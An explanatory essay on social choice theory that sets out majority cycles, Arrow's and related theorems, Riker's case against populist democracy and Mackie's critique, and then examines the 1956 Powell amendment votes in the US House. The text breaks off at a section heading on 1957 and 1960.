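# Riker's case against the popular will and Mackie's re-examination of his evidence

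## Majority cycles, Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

William Riker (1920–1993) was an American political scientist at the University of Rochester who brought game theory and mathematical models into the study of politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voting cannot reveal a will of the people, because majority preferences can form cycles and politicians can manipulate results. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical episodes Riker had offered as evidence and argued that none of them contains such a cycle. In this dispute, "populism" is the view that a vote reveals what the people want and that policy should follow it. This meaning is unrelated to the parties now called populist. Riker rejected populism and defended "liberalism", the view that the only justification for elections is that they let voters remove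 officials.

Riker drew his premises from social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he read the field's best-known result, Arrow's theorem, as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Whether that reading is justified depends on the theorems' exact conditions, which loose paraphrases often omit.

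### A majority cycle

Suppose voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. A full list of every voter's ranking, like this one, is a preference profile. When the options are compared two at a time, a majority prefers A to B (voters 1 and 3), B to C (voters 1 and 2) and C to A (voters 2 and 3). This is a majority cycle, and it leaves the group without a consistent ranking even though every voter has one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785.

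Majority cycles do not depend on close margins. If each of the three voters stands for a third of a large electorate, then whichever option wins, two thirds of the electorate would prefer the same alternative to it.

If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order of the votes settles the result:

| First vote | Option held back | Final winner |
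|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C |
| B against C | A | A |
| A against C | B | B |

The option held back until the end always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can produce any of the three results without any voter changing their mind. Choosing which options come to a vote, and in what order, to steer the result is called agenda control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that Kenneth Arrow, the economist behind the theorem, eventually gave this problem as his reason for wanting collective preferences to be consistent, arguing that consistency makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it.

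### Three voting rules and one set of voters

Voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Here A wins with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank A last.

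A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. In this profile it is C, who beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, as in a three-way cycle.

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives points for each place in a voter's ranking and adds them up. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. A candidate's Borda score equals the total votes they would get across all the one-to-one contests. B finishes ahead of C, despite losing to C by one vote, because B beats D by 21 to 0 while C beats D only by 14 to 7.

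So B's lead over C depends on where voters rank D, whom nobody ranks first. Suppose the seven voters in the third row change their minds about D and rank the candidates B, C, D, A. C's score rises to 45 while B's stays at 44, so C wins, even though no voter has changed their ranking of B relative to C.

### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had taken particular voting rules and studied their properties. Arrow (1951) worked in the other direction. He began with properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. His setting is a fixed set of options and a finite number of voters, each of whom ranks the options, with ties allowed. A rule takes the whole profile and returns a collective comparison of every pair of options. In the form that has since become standard, the conditions are these:

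- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible profile. For three voters and three options that means 2,197 profiles, since each voter has 13 possible rankings once ties count.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
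- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile and for every pair of options.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If each voter ranks X against Y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of X against Y is the same in both.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule satisfies all five.

Each of these rules violates exactly one of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates social ordering, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count violates independence, as the change of mind about D showed. Making one voter a dictator violates non-dictatorship. A ranking fixed in advance, regardless of what the voters prefer, violates weak Pareto.

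Independence is the condition people most often misdescribe. It concerns two profiles over the same options, not what happens when an option drops out. Arrow himself confused matters by illustrating it with a candidate who dies after the polls close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the natural way to imagine this case is that everyone's preferences stay the same, so there is no second profile to compare with the first. Whether a good voting rule should satisfy independence is a separate dispute.

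The theorem also does not measure how often a voting rule fails, since failure on a single profile is enough to disqualify the rule. If three voters have strict rankings of three options, there are 216 possible profiles, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them. Those 12 disqualify majority voting under Arrow's conditions, even if real voters never hold such rankings.

### Why preferences on one line produce no cycle

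The unrestricted domain condition allows the 12 awkward profiles. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed what happens when preferences have more structure. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences over tax rates are plausibly single-peaked.

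The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. Their favorites differ, but each bear likes the porridge less the further its temperature is from that bear's favorite in either direction. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, while Papa and Baby prefer warm to cold and hot to cold. The collective ranking by majority vote is therefore warm, hot, cold.

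The preferences that produce the cycle among A, B and C cannot all be single-peaked on one line, because each option is some voter's last choice. One of any three options on a line lies between the other two, and a single-peaked voter never ranks that middle option last.

The general argument uses the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite option. If the number of voters is odd and their rankings have no ties, the median voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies at the same point or further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same holds for options to the right, so the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Preferences among any three options are still single-peaked when the rest are ignored, so one of the three beats the other two, and they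 cannot form a cycle. Without ties, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles cannot occur either.

The guarantee of a consistent majority ranking depends on the number of voters being odd. Two voters who rank the options C, A, B and B, C, A are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A, so the results do not form a consistent ranking. Single-peakedness is also stricter than necessary. Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that majority preferences stay consistent if, for every three options, there is one that no voter ranks best, or one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks worst. How closely actual electorates fit either pattern is an empirical question.

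### Strategic voting

Everything so far assumes that voters report their true rankings. C beats B by 45 to 44 in the Borda count in the version of the 21-voter example where seven voters rank the candidates B, C, D, A. One of those seven could submit the ballot B, D, A, C instead. C would then drop to 43 points, and B would win with 44. The voter prefers B to C, and so gets a better result by voting against their true ranking, which is called strategic voting.

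Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) each proved that the problem is not limited to Borda. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates their theorem, no rule that chooses a winner from voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions: it accepts every possible profile, always names exactly one winner, lets each of at least three options win under some profile, has no dictator, and never gives a voter a reason to submit a false ranking. A dictator here is a voter who always gets an outcome they consider at least as good as any other the rule can produce.

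Again, a rule counts as manipulable if a voter could gain by misreporting in just one profile. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or whether voters would take them. The voter in the Borda example had to know that C led by a single point. For some rules, finding the best false ballot is also computationally very hard. The problem can be avoided by majority voting between only two options, which gives nobody a reason to lie, or by a rule that picks the median voter's favourite when preferences are single-peaked.

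Agenda setters can still control the outcome when voters are strategic, however. Suppose that in the three-voter cycle, A faces B first and the winner faces C. Voters who look ahead can see that A would lose to C and B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. Voter 1 therefore votes for B rather than A, and B wins instead of C. Under the other two orders, the winner changes from A to C and from B to A. Each option still wins under one of the orders, so the chair only has to choose a different one.

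*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) extends this to an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals to voters who foresee what will follow. Suppose that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer. Then, given enough rounds, the group may adopt her favourite even if no majority prefers it to the initial policy.

### Several issues at once

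Black's result needs a single line. With two or more issues, policies become points in a space, and the usual assumption is that each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Suppose three voters are deciding on changes to school spending and road spending. Voter 1 wants no change, or (0, 0). Voter 2 wants four units more for schools, (4, 0), and voter 3 wants four more for roads, (0, 4). The policy in force is (1, 1), and someone proposes the following sequence:

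| Policy in force | Proposal | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2.9, 2.9) | 2 and 3 |
| (2.9, 2.9) | (2.9, −2.8) | 1 and 2 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | (−2.8, −2.8) | 1 and 3 |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | (6.7, 6.7) | 2 and 3 |

Each proposal lies just short of the current policy's mirror image across the line through two voters' ideal points, so it is slightly closer to both points than the current policy is. Four majority votes take spending well above what anyone wanted on either item. All three voters are now further from their ideal points than at the start, so they would all vote to go back to (1, 1), which completes the cycle.

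A policy is stable if no majority prefers another policy to it, and the set of stable policies is called the core. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if the core is empty, a suitable series of votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) restates the result in this form. Norman Schofield (1978) extended the analysis to preferences that vary smoothly but do not depend on distance alone. Together these are known as the McKelvey–Schofield results, or the "chaos theorem".

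With an odd number of voters, a stable policy under these assumptions is also the Condorcet winner, so it beats any rival in one vote. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove that with an even number of voters, four or more, and a single stable policy inside the policy space, some finite series of majority votes leads to that policy from any starting point. McKelvey, by contrast, found that a series of votes could lead to any policy.

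In Bhattacharya and Ciardiello's setting, though, a policy is stable only if the voters pair off, with the two ideal points of each pair on opposite sides of it. Four voters at the corners of a quadrilateral easily meet this condition at the point where the diagonals cross. A large electorate with views on several issues would meet it only by a remarkable coincidence. Of all the theorems, this one comes closest to making cycles look normal, and within the model an empty core should probably count as the usual case.

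But the model covers every conceivable policy, while real votes involve only a few. It also assumes that voters are sincere, and it shows that a route exists, not that anyone will propose the steps. If the ballot in the spending example contained only the three voters' ideal points, voter 1's position of no change would beat each of the others by two votes to one, and there would be no cycle.

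## Riker's argument that votes cannot reveal a popular will

Arrow's theorem and the results that followed it describe how voting rules turn rankings into decisions. They contain no claim about a will of the people, so Riker had to add his own premises to use them against populism. Weale (1984), in *Social Choice Versus Populism?*, read the 1982 book alongside Riker's earlier work, back to a 1953 textbook. He thought Riker had long wanted to show that technical political science matters to the philosophy of democracy. If Weale is right, the premises Riker added deserve as much attention as the theorems.

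The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Fair voting rules can pick different winners from the same profile, and nothing marks one of them as the right rule. A result therefore reflects the rule as well as the voters.
2. Strategic voting or agenda control can change the result under any of these rules.
3. Nobody can observe voters' true preferences, so nobody can tell which results came from manipulation.
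4. Results therefore have no meaning as statements of what the people want.

Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, divides the argument into five steps, starting with cycles. Cycles can let an agenda setter choose the winner. They also add to the doubt about voting rules because, as Dowding (2006) explains in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, a rule that lets a cycle appear gives no stable result, and a rule that prevents the cycle from appearing produces a winner that the voters' rankings do not single out.

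The 21 voters in the earlier example elect A under plurality rule, B under the Borda count and C under pairwise majority voting. Saying which of the three the voters as a group preferred requires combining their rankings, and every way of combining them is itself a voting rule. As Dowding points out, this leaves no independent measure of the correct result to test the rules against. How often the rules disagree in practice is a separate question.

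The claim that manipulation is possible under any rule has two exceptions. Dowding notes that voters have no reason to misreport their preferences if one randomly drawn ballot decides the election. Voters also gain nothing by misreporting in a majority vote between two options. Neither exception helps the populist much, since few people want elections by lottery and someone still has to choose the two options.

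### One voting record, two sets of preferences

Suppose three councillors are considering a new park. They vote first on whether to add a car park to the plan, and then on whether to build the park at all. These are their true rankings:

| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No park | Plain park | Park with car park |
| 2 | Plain park | No park | Park with car park |
| 3 | Park with car park | Plain park | No park |

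The plain park is the Condorcet winner. If everyone votes sincerely, councillors 1 and 2 reject the car park, councillors 2 and 3 approve the plain park, and the town gets it. But councillor 1 would rather have no park, and so votes with councillor 3 to add the car park, then with councillor 2 to defeat the amended plan.

The minutes would record that councillor 1 voted for the car park and then against the park. A sincere councillor who ranked no park first, a park with a car park second and a plain park last would have cast the same votes. If councillor 1 had this ranking instead of the original one, the majorities would form a cycle: no park beats the park with a car park, which beats the plain park, which beats no park.

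So the recorded votes could have come about in two ways. Either a councillor voted insincerely to defeat a Condorcet winner, or everyone voted sincerely and there was no Condorcet winner. Riker claims that, because preferences are hidden, we always face this ambiguity when we look at a result.

### What "arbitrary" and "meaningless" mean

A result can be "arbitrary" in the sense used here without being random or unpredictable. A chair who knows the rankings in a three-way cycle can predict the winner of a sincere vote with certainty. Dowding first explains the word as meaning that a result cannot reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences. A few pages later he says that the result does not necessarily reflect their sincere preferences. The theorems support only the second, weaker claim, since they do not show that a rule went wrong in any particular election.

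The legal scholar Saul Levmore uses "arbitrary" in a milder sense in *Public Choice Defended*, his 2005 review of Mackie's book. He calls a democratic result arbitrary to a degree because the same voters could have produced a different one. He adds that the result still comes from the options that could win majority support, whereas a dictator is almost sure to impose rules that no majority would support. His description fits pairwise majority votes better than plurality elections, because a plurality winner can lose every one-to-one contest, as happens in the 21-voter example.

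Levmore also gives an example in which the choice of rule makes no difference. If nine out of ten members of a community want taxes as low as possible, low taxes would beat medium and high taxes under plurality rule, the Borda count and pairwise voting.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes Riker's fuller definition of populism, which adds that the people are free when their wishes are law. Riker wrote that this view fails "merely because it is empty", not because it is immoral. On Ingham's reading, a phrase such as "the will of the majority" often refers to nothing even though it is grammatical, like "the largest natural number".

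He illustrates this with a public whose preferences form a three-way cycle over whether to escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. Whatever the government does, most citizens think one of the other policies would have been better, so no single policy is "what the majority wants".

Every citizen in this example has a complete and consistent ranking, so Riker could grant that voters know exactly what they want. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, by contrast, had attacked the idea of a popular will in 1942 by arguing that individual citizens' political opinions are incoherent.

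But the argument from hidden preferences does not lead to emptiness in this sense. In the first history of the park vote, the majority wants the plain park, even though the minutes don't record it. Similarly, "the number of fish in the lake" refers to a number even if nobody knows it. Riker used "meaningless" both where there is no popular will to find and where there may be one that nobody can identify, but these two conclusions require different evidence.

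### Three kinds of populism

Dowding finds three views under the name of populism in Riker's book, and the premises do not threaten them equally.

According to one of these views, voting discovers an objective common good. Each citizen sets private interests aside and gives an opinion about what is in the common interest, and counting the votes gives the answer. Riker began with this definition but, in Dowding's judgement, never really attacked it. He moved at once to treating votes as expressions of preference. A voter may prefer whatever seems best for society, but such a preference is still not a judgement that a proposition is true.

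Philosophers who defend this view call it epistemic democracy. They rely partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If voters judge independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in the larger group is almost certain to be wrong.

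In 1986 Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, and separately Joshua Cohen, used the epistemic view to reply to Riker. As Mackie reports their argument, a vote can be useful to a populist without defining the general will, because it can be imperfect evidence of a standard that exists independently of the vote, and that evidence may support a range of acceptable policies instead of a single one. Cohen added that he could think of no theorist who held the purely procedural view Riker had attributed to populists.

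Mackie thinks this reply corrects Riker's portrait of the populist but does not defeat his argument. A follower of Riker could accept that an objective common good exists and still say that votes fail to reveal it, because voters manipulate the outcome and different voting rules give different results. The jury theorem assumes that each ballot reports the voter's actual judgement. If people vote strategically, the count could be misleading even when they are competent.

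Another kind of populist gives up the objective common good but holds that there is one correct way to add up people's preferences. Riker challenged this view by arguing, with support from Arrow's theorem, that fair voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. If they do, none of those winners can be considered the unique expression of what the voters prefer. This seems to be the most successful part of Riker's case, although the view it refutes is demanding.

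A more modest populist accepts that several voting rules are defensible. On this view, a society can adopt one of them, such as the Borda count or pairwise majority voting, and treat the winner as what the people want, even if another rule would have picked a different winner. Riker therefore needed a further argument, which he based on manipulation and hidden preferences. He argued that even under an agreed rule, nobody can tell whether the actual winner is the one that sincere ballots would have produced.

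In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie takes Riker's target to be any theory of democracy that depends on a systematic connection between citizens' opinions and public policy. This is a looser requirement than a correct sum of preferences, and Dowding suspects that the democracy Mackie defends is somewhat broader than the populism Riker attacked. A systematic connection could survive many manipulated votes if policy still usually moved with opinion, so Riker would have to show that manipulation is common, not just possible.

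### From "sometimes" to "never"

Riker wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". In the same passage, he called it "possible, even probable" that vote trading is commonplace and concluded that, if so, all voting is meaningless. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes this passage and argues that he treats a hypothetical possibility as a fact.

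Mackie objects that even if undetected manipulation is possible in any one vote, it does not follow that it is possible in all votes taken together, just as any horse in a race might win but they cannot all win. Dowding compares the inference to that of a husband who is unsure what his wife has just said and concludes that he can never be sure what she has said. Dowding concedes that Riker sometimes seems to reason this way, but denies that Riker's main claim depends on it.

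Riker could reply that doubt about each vote separately may be enough for his argument, because a populist wants to say that a particular result expresses the popular will. But how much doubt is reasonable depends on how common manipulation is. If it changes one result in twenty, and we can't tell which, we can still be 95 per cent confident in a result about which we know nothing else. Perhaps we should be less confident about close votes with high stakes, where manipulators have most to gain. Still, an average error rate of that kind would make votes imperfect evidence rather than meaningless.

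In another passage quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, Riker asserts that manipulation is frequent as well as unidentified. This version of the argument does not infer "never" from "sometimes", but it needs historical support. According to Dowding, critics say that Riker's school surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Mackie devotes eight of his book's eighteen chapters to arguing that manipulation is rare in real politics, and Dowding considers this Mackie's strongest argument.

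A short list of examples does not prove that manipulation is rare, because successful manipulators may leave little trace, but it is weak evidence that manipulation is frequent. Strategic voting might be more common, but Dowding only guesses that it accounts for at most 5 to 10 per cent of ballots in elections. That share also does not show how often strategic ballots changed a result.

### Knowing the preferences

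Mackie also accuses Riker of inconsistency. An agenda setter needs a good idea of how preferences are distributed to steer a vote, so Riker cannot claim both that agenda setters succeed and that nobody can know people's preferences.

This is not decisive as a point about the agenda setter alone, because a manipulator can know things that other people do not. Dowding mentions Charles Plott and Michael Levine, who manipulated their flying club's decision about which planes to buy and published an account in 1978. He criticises Mackie for leaving the case out of his book out of distaste, and concludes that successful manipulation depends on unequal information, because two well-informed members can exploit preferences that the rest of the club cannot see.

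The objection is harder to answer when it is applied to Riker's historical work. To present past votes as examples of manipulation, he had to say what the voters had really wanted. If letters, speeches and earlier votes are good enough evidence for that, they can also identify sincere votes. His examples are therefore inconsistent with his claim that manipulation can never be identified. The consistent position is that a recorded vote does not reveal preferences on its own, but other evidence sometimes does. Populists can accept that as a reasonable warning about how to read election returns.

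Strategic voters also sometimes say openly what they are doing. Mackie points to two of Riker's own cases from the US Congress in which members told their audiences that their votes were strategic. Mackie was a lobbyist and campaign organiser before graduate school, and he writes that the models he was taught there bore no relation to his experience of politics.

The other side can also respond. In pairwise majority voting, Mackie argues, misrepresenting preferences succeeds only if there is a cycle or if one side fails to answer strategy with strategy. The park vote illustrates this:

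| Vote on the car park | Plan that goes forward | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | Plain park | Plain park |
| Councillor 1 votes for it insincerely | Park with car park | No park |
| Councillor 1 votes for it and councillor 3 against it, both insincerely | Plain park | Plain park |

Councillor 3 likes the car park but can see that the amended plan will fail, and so votes against the amendment to save the plain park. Two of the three councillors have then voted insincerely, but the result is the same as if everyone had voted sincerely. This defence works only if councillor 3 knows the others' rankings and can explain a vote against the car park to supporters who wanted one. A politician who cannot explain such a vote may support the car park anyway, knowing that the amended plan will fail.

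Mackie goes further and argues that strategic voting often improves results. He cites a 2006 analysis by William Bianco and colleagues of laboratory experiments that assigned each participant an ideal point and paid them more the closer the group's decision came to it. The researchers calculated the "uncovered set". A policy belongs to this set if, against every rival, it either wins directly or beats another policy that beats the rival. Strategic voters should end up in this set, and 93 per cent of the experimental results fell within it. When at least some voters hold central positions, the set tends to be small and close to the middle.

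This is good evidence against the idea that strategic voting could produce any outcome, but it is weaker as a defence of a popular will. Mackie notes that when a group is dividing a sum of money, the uncovered set covers nearly the whole range of ideal points. Ingham criticises the use of such experiments in Mackie's 2003 book, pointing out that researchers designed them to study committees with no Condorcet winner. A committee may settle on a central policy even though a majority of its members would prefer another.

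### Options that never reach the ballot

Dowding defends Riker by suggesting that nearly everyone votes tactically nearly every time, though not necessarily by hiding a preference from an opponent. Riker identified the general will with the electorate's sincere preferences, which in Arrow's framework are complete rankings of every possible state of society. No ballot records anything like this. The person a voter would most like to see in office is usually not a candidate, and writing in that person's name, where the rules allow it, is unlikely to get them elected. So voters choose from the candidates who have a chance.

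A short ballot makes cycles less likely, and a two-candidate ballot makes them impossible, but only by leaving options out. Levmore likewise says that limiting votes to two alternatives should not ease misgivings about democracy. Dowding thinks this vindicates Riker's conclusion that voting lets people reject candidates but does not reveal a general will.

The defence is sound as far as it goes, but it changes the claim from votes giving a false record of what people want to votes giving an incomplete one. A sincere vote for the plain park over no park shows which of the two the councillors preferred, even if all three would have liked a library better. A populist can give up the complete ranking of all possible societies and still hold that a fair vote shows what people want from the options before them. It then matters a great deal who chose those options, so agenda control remains a serious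 worry, but it is a worry about particular ballots that people can investigate.

Dowding asks whether his own argument is absurd, and concedes that anyone using it to prove markets superior to democracy would undermine their own case. Someone who buys beer instead of champagne reveals what they prefer given their budget, not how they rank all possible purchases. If votes are meaningless because they record choices under constraints, purchases are meaningless too. This is awkward for Riker, who, according to Mackie, recommended replacing much of democracy with markets in work he published with Barry Weingast in 1988.

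### How far Riker softened his claims

Riker seems to have shifted his emphasis over the following decade but kept the argument. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, read him as arguing that disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation are pervasive and determine political change. In his 1988 work with Weingast, Riker shows little sign of retreating from the book's practical conclusions.

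By 1993, the year he died, Riker was describing a different stage of politics. *An Intellectual Odyssey* quotes a passage from his *Agenda Formation* in which the subjects people discuss as possible matters for decision form a "misty swamp". Politicians use constitutional restrictions, rhetoric and "heresthetic" to draw from this swamp the issues that a group actually considers. Heresthetic is Riker's word for winning by restructuring the choice, for example by adding an issue that splits a majority.

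This later account is easier to defend than the claim that all results are meaningless. It holds that politicians influence which questions people vote on, but it leaves open how accurately the votes reflect people's preferences. It is close to the position that Dowding defends on Riker's behalf. Others in the Rochester tradition were more willing to correct the original argument. Dowding notes that some of them concluded that Riker had misinterpreted some of the "chaos" results and so exaggerated how unstable politics is.

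## The school aid bill of 1956 and the Powell amendment

In 1956 a general bill for federal aid to education reached the floor of the US House of Representatives for the first time. It would have paid for school construction. The House added a condition about segregated schools and then defeated the bill. Riker argued that a majority had wanted school aid and lost it because of the condition. Whether he was right depends on a vote that the House never held, so the case shows how people infer a majority cycle from legislative records.

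Adam Clayton Powell Jr. proposed the condition. He had joined the House in 1945 and, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill*, was the first Black member from New York. His amendment denied the money to any state that did not comply with the decisions of the Supreme Court, which had ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Powell argued that federal money for segregated schools would encourage southern districts to evade the ruling, and that the new buildings would be in the wrong places once schools were desegregated. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* reported these reasons while the bill was held up in the House Rules Committee, and blamed the delay on the amendment.

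### Two recorded votes and a missing one

A roll call is a recorded vote that shows how each member voted. The House held one on the amendment on 5 July 1956, listed in Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and another on final passage. Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, give both totals:

| Comparison | Votes in 1956 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
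| Amended bill against plain bill | 225–192 | Amended bill |
| No bill against amended bill | 224–194 | No bill |
| Plain bill against no bill | No vote | Unknown |

The third row is empty because of the order in which Congress votes. Members first choose between a bill and its amended form, then between the winner and the status quo. Once the amendment passes, they never vote between the plain bill and the status quo.

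If a majority preferred the plain bill to the status quo of no bill, and members voted sincerely, the three majorities form a cycle. If a majority preferred the status quo to the plain bill, the status quo beats both versions of the bill and is the Condorcet winner. The bill would then have failed with or without the amendment.

The individual votes narrow this down a little. There are six ways to rank the three options without ties, and a sincere member with each ranking would have voted as follows:

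| Ranking, best to worst | Amendment | Passage as amended | Plain bill or no bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended, plain, none | Yes | Yes | Plain bill |
| Amended, none, plain | Yes | Yes | No bill |
| Plain, amended, none | No | Yes | Plain bill |
| Plain, none, amended | No | No | Plain bill |
| None, amended, plain | Yes | No | No bill |
| None, plain, amended | No | No | No bill |

Members who switched between the two votes are easy to classify. Those who voted no and then yes preferred the plain bill to no bill, and those who voted yes and then no preferred no bill to the plain bill. Members who voted the same way twice are harder to classify. A member who voted yes twice might have supported school aid with or without the condition, or might have preferred no aid to aid for segregated schools. A member who voted no twice might have been a southern Democrat who wanted the money but not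 the condition, or might have opposed federal aid altogether.

Riker's case depends on members who voted against the amended bill but would have voted for the plain one. On final passage the vote was 194 to 224, so a majority was 210. If all 194 supporters of the amended bill would also have voted for the plain one, it needed 16 more votes from the 224 who voted no. It needed another vote for each supporter who would have opposed the plain bill because it funded segregated schools. Sixteen is not many, and southern Democrats were the obvious candidates, but the roll calls cannot show whether enough of them would have voted for the plain bill.

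### Riker's two versions

In *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) distinguishes two accounts that Riker gave of these votes. In the first, there may have been a natural cycle, meaning one in members' sincere preferences, or opponents of school aid may have defeated the majority by voting strategically.

The two explanations assign different rankings to the members who voted for the amendment and then against the bill. In a natural cycle, they disliked federal aid but preferred aid with Powell's condition to aid without it. If they were voting strategically, they ranked the amended bill last and supported the amendment because they expected it to make the bill impossible to pass. The plain bill would then have been a Condorcet winner that lost, like the plain park in the earlier example, and there would have been no cycle.

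The strategic explanation requires at least 17 of the 225 votes for the amendment to have been insincere, assuming that its opponents voted sincerely. Switching 17 votes from yes to no would have changed the result from 225–192 to 208–209. Both explanations also depend on there having been a majority for the plain bill, so evidence against that majority is a problem for Riker whichever he chooses.

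In his second version, Riker dropped the natural cycle, revised the strategic explanation and gave new estimates of how preferences were distributed in the House. He then had to explain why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation didn't counter the opponents' strategy by voting against the amendment, as councillor 3 did over the car park.

According to Mackie, Riker answered that these members were constrained by their constituents' irrational preferences. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, drawing partly on a 1985 article that Riker wrote with Arthur Denzau and Kenneth Shepsle, attribute the members' votes to the difficulty of explaining a strategic vote to constituents. On an issue as prominent as segregation, a vote against the amendment would look like a betrayal, so the representative votes sincerely and accepts the loss of the bill.

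A voter who knows how their representative voted on Powell's amendment, but nothing about the bill's prospects, could reasonably draw the wrong conclusion. Riker's explanation is therefore more plausible than Mackie's title suggests, though it still requires members to have believed that the amendment would probably kill the bill.

### Was there a majority for the plain bill?

Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers offered a third account of the case in their 1990 article *Sophisticated Voting in Congress*. They are among the scholars who find little evidence of strategic voting in Congress, which this literature usually calls "sophisticated" voting. Mackie builds on their model. John Gilmour disputed the cycle in his 2001 article *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary*. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, all three critiques use different methods but challenge the same premise, that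 a majority of southern Democrats supported the school bill before Powell offered his amendment.

If the critics are right about the southern Democrats, many of those who voted no twice had the last ranking in the table above, opposing federal aid and opposing it even more with a condition attached. Supporters of the plain bill would then have struggled to find the 16 extra votes it needed.

Evidence also suggests that many Republicans had a separate reason to vote against the bill. In a debate on 25 July 1957 (Congressional Record, 1957), the Indiana Republican Charles Halleck recalled that his party had wanted to replace the 1956 bill with something closer to the Eisenhower administration's plan. That version took account of need and encouraged state and local effort. Republicans voted for it "almost solidly", he said, and he had warned at the time that the bill would be defeated without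 it. The motion to substitute the administration's programme failed by 158 to 262 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*).

Halleck was defending the president a year after the event, so his explanation may be a little too convenient. Even if it is true, northern and southern Democrats might have passed the bill without the amendment, with the help of a few Republicans. But his explanation does make the Republican no votes on final passage weak evidence that the amendment had changed anyone's mind.

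Members also had more than three options. Another proposal would have distributed aid according to the federal taxes collected in each state. In the same 1957 debate, Representative Bailey of West Virginia said that members at a committee stage in 1956 had adopted this plan as a substitute for the whole bill, then discovered that they had removed the Powell amendment and reversed themselves to restore it. The full House rejected the tax formula by 168 to 250, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 121*. Including the tax formula and the administration's plan, there were five options and ten possible one-to-one comparisons, of which the four roll calls could settle at most four.

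The strongest evidence for Riker came from party archives. Lawrence Evans and three colleagues presented a conference paper in 2003 that used the Democratic leadership's whip count for the 1956 bill. A whip count is a private poll of a party's members before an important vote. According to Evans's *Growing the Vote* (2011), Democratic regional whips polled the members in their areas, and leaders generally classified each member as "yes", "leaning yes", "undecided", "leaning no", "no" or no response.

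According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's account of the findings, a substantial number of southern Democrats were recorded as "yes" or "leaning yes" on a straight vote on the bill. Evans and his colleagues concluded that the bill would have passed easily on such a vote, that there had been a cycle, and that the Powell amendment had killed the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins find these conclusions persuasive.

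This evidence bears directly on the missing comparison because it comes from the right House and concerns the right bill. But a whip count is only a forecast, which leaders take partly to learn whom to lobby, and a member who is "leaning yes" in private may not vote yes in public. Evans also notes that records from the minority party's whips survive only for the 1970s and for 1989 to 1993, so there is no matching Republican count for 1956. The prediction that the bill would have passed easily therefore depends on some other estimate of Republican support.

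### What happened in 1957 and 1960

The House voted on school construction again in the next two Congresses:

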